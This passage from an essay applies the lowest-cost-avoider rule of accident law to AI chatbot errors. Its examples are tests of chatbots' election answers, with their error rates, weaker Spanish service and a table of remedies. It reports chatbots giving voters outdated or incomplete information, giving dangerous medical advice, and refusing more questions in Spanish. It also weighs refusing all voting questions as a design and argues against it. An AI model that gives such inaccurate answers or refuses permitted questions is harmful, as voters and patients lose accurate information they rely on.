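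A common rule in the economics of accident law assigns the duty of care to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. This rule would place some duties on users. A lawyer who cites a court case can look it up in a legal database within minutes, and only the lawyer knows which cases will end up in the filing. Maitra and colleagues accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers who submitted false citations from AI, and they write that they don't want to excuse individual misuse. The dispute is therefore about how far users' duties extend.

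The rule puts other duties on the maker. When a chatbot told the person with a bleed around the brain to lie down in a dark room, that person could have discovered the mistake only by asking a doctor, while the maker could test thousands of such descriptions before release. If a ranking tool is biased, the duty falls on the maker or the employer, since either can audit the results. Even when the user causes the error by leaving out a fact, the maker may be able to prevent it more easily. Symptom checkers that interviewed users first were more accurate than one that let users lead, and a company has to program those questions only once.

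Applied mechanically, the rule can produce unfair results. If cost means lost wages, an hour of a cleaner's time costs less than an hour of an engineer's, so the rule could assign the checking to the people with the least money. The rule should at least account for how much longer a check takes someone without the relevant education, and how likely the check is to succeed. A check that catches nothing doesn't prevent harm, however little it costs. General disclaimers have this problem, because they take a company one line of text to add, but there is little evidence that they change what people accept.

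Teaching someone to check an output doesn't by itself make them liable for missing an error. Children learn to look both ways before crossing a road, but a driver who runs a red light is still at fault. Elish's cases show how people confuse being taught to check with being liable after an accident, when the nearest person is easy to identify and the designers are far away. Employers and courts could avoid this by asking what the person could see and how much time they had, as well as whether they had taken a course.

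### Chatbots' answers about voting

A test from the American midterm elections of November 2026 shows how duties divide between users and AI makers in practice. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The nonprofit hired a firm called Dewey Digital to ask each product common questions about 63 closely contested races, worded exactly as Google's autocomplete suggests. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

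Innovating for the Public Good found faults in about a third of Claude's answers on voting, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The choice of chatbot affected the quality of the answers more than the question did. A voter who knew these figures could switch to a more accurate chatbot, but only the makers can fix the less accurate ones.

Other tests used different methods, so their figures aren't directly comparable. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of voting answers in one study were incomplete or outdated. Expert raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a test of older models such as Llama 2. One model generated the claim that Californians could vote by text message. A study in States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that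 accuracy had improved but answers were often incomplete.

As the crude errors have disappeared, the remaining ones have become harder for voters to notice. Many voters would doubt that they could vote by text message, but few would notice that an answer had left out a step or hadn't directed them to an official source. The States United Democracy Center is still concerned about gaps of this kind.

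Following the chatbot's links may not help either. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every American county. The errors often came from websites that the chatbots cited, so a voter who clicked the link would have found the same false information. Some of those sites also appeared to have been written with AI. Teaching people to check an answer's sources would have failed here, but teaching them to check with the election office could have worked.

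| Problem | What a voter could do | What the maker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated registration deadline | Compare it with the state election office's website | Use a verified, current list of dates |
| Senate race that isn't on the ballot | Compare it with an official sample ballot | Check races against official ballots |
| Missing step, such as enclosing a form with a postal vote | Little, without reading the full official instructions | Include every required step or link to the official page |
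| False claim with a link to a false website | Ignore the link and go to the election office | Exclude unreliable websites |
| No answer to a question in Spanish | Ask in English, if able to | Make the Spanish service as good as the English one |

The last row matters for the argument about inequality. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish. Even a Spanish speaker with excellent checking habits would have had fewer usable answers and sources than an English speaker.

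Under the rule about the cheapest remedy, responsibility here falls fairly clearly on the maker. Suppose a million voters each ask a chatbot one question about voting, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead them. If every voter spent three minutes on an official website to catch those 59,000 answers, the checking would take 50,000 hours. If the maker spent 40 hours on each of the 50 states to keep a verified list of dates and rules, the work would take 2,000 hours. On these invented figures, the maker's remedy takes 1/25 of the time, and it also protects people who would never have checked.

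Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, similarly told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools should ideally draw on a curated, verified database instead of the whole internet. But Schaul and Duncan report that OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information, and the partnerships did not prevent significant errors. A company would also have to make sure that its chatbot used the verified information in its answers, and test whether it did.

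Makers could also have their chatbots refuse all questions about voting and link to the election office. That would prevent nearly all false answers about deadlines, but Velez advises asking what voters would do otherwise, since few will spend hours on research at a county clerk's office. A voter who needs only a date loses little by going to the official website, which is as quick as a chatbot. But a voter who wants to compare ten candidates for a local office may have to choose between an imperfect AI answer and no information at all.

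Until the makers fix these errors, voters still need some protection, and the useful lesson for them is to get dates and rules from the election office. It takes a minute to teach and doesn't require anyone to judge whether a fluent paragraph is accurate. Voters can't learn from experience which chatbot is safest, because most of them ask such questions only every year or two and may never find out that an answer was wrong. They depend on someone else to test the chatbots and publish the results before the election.
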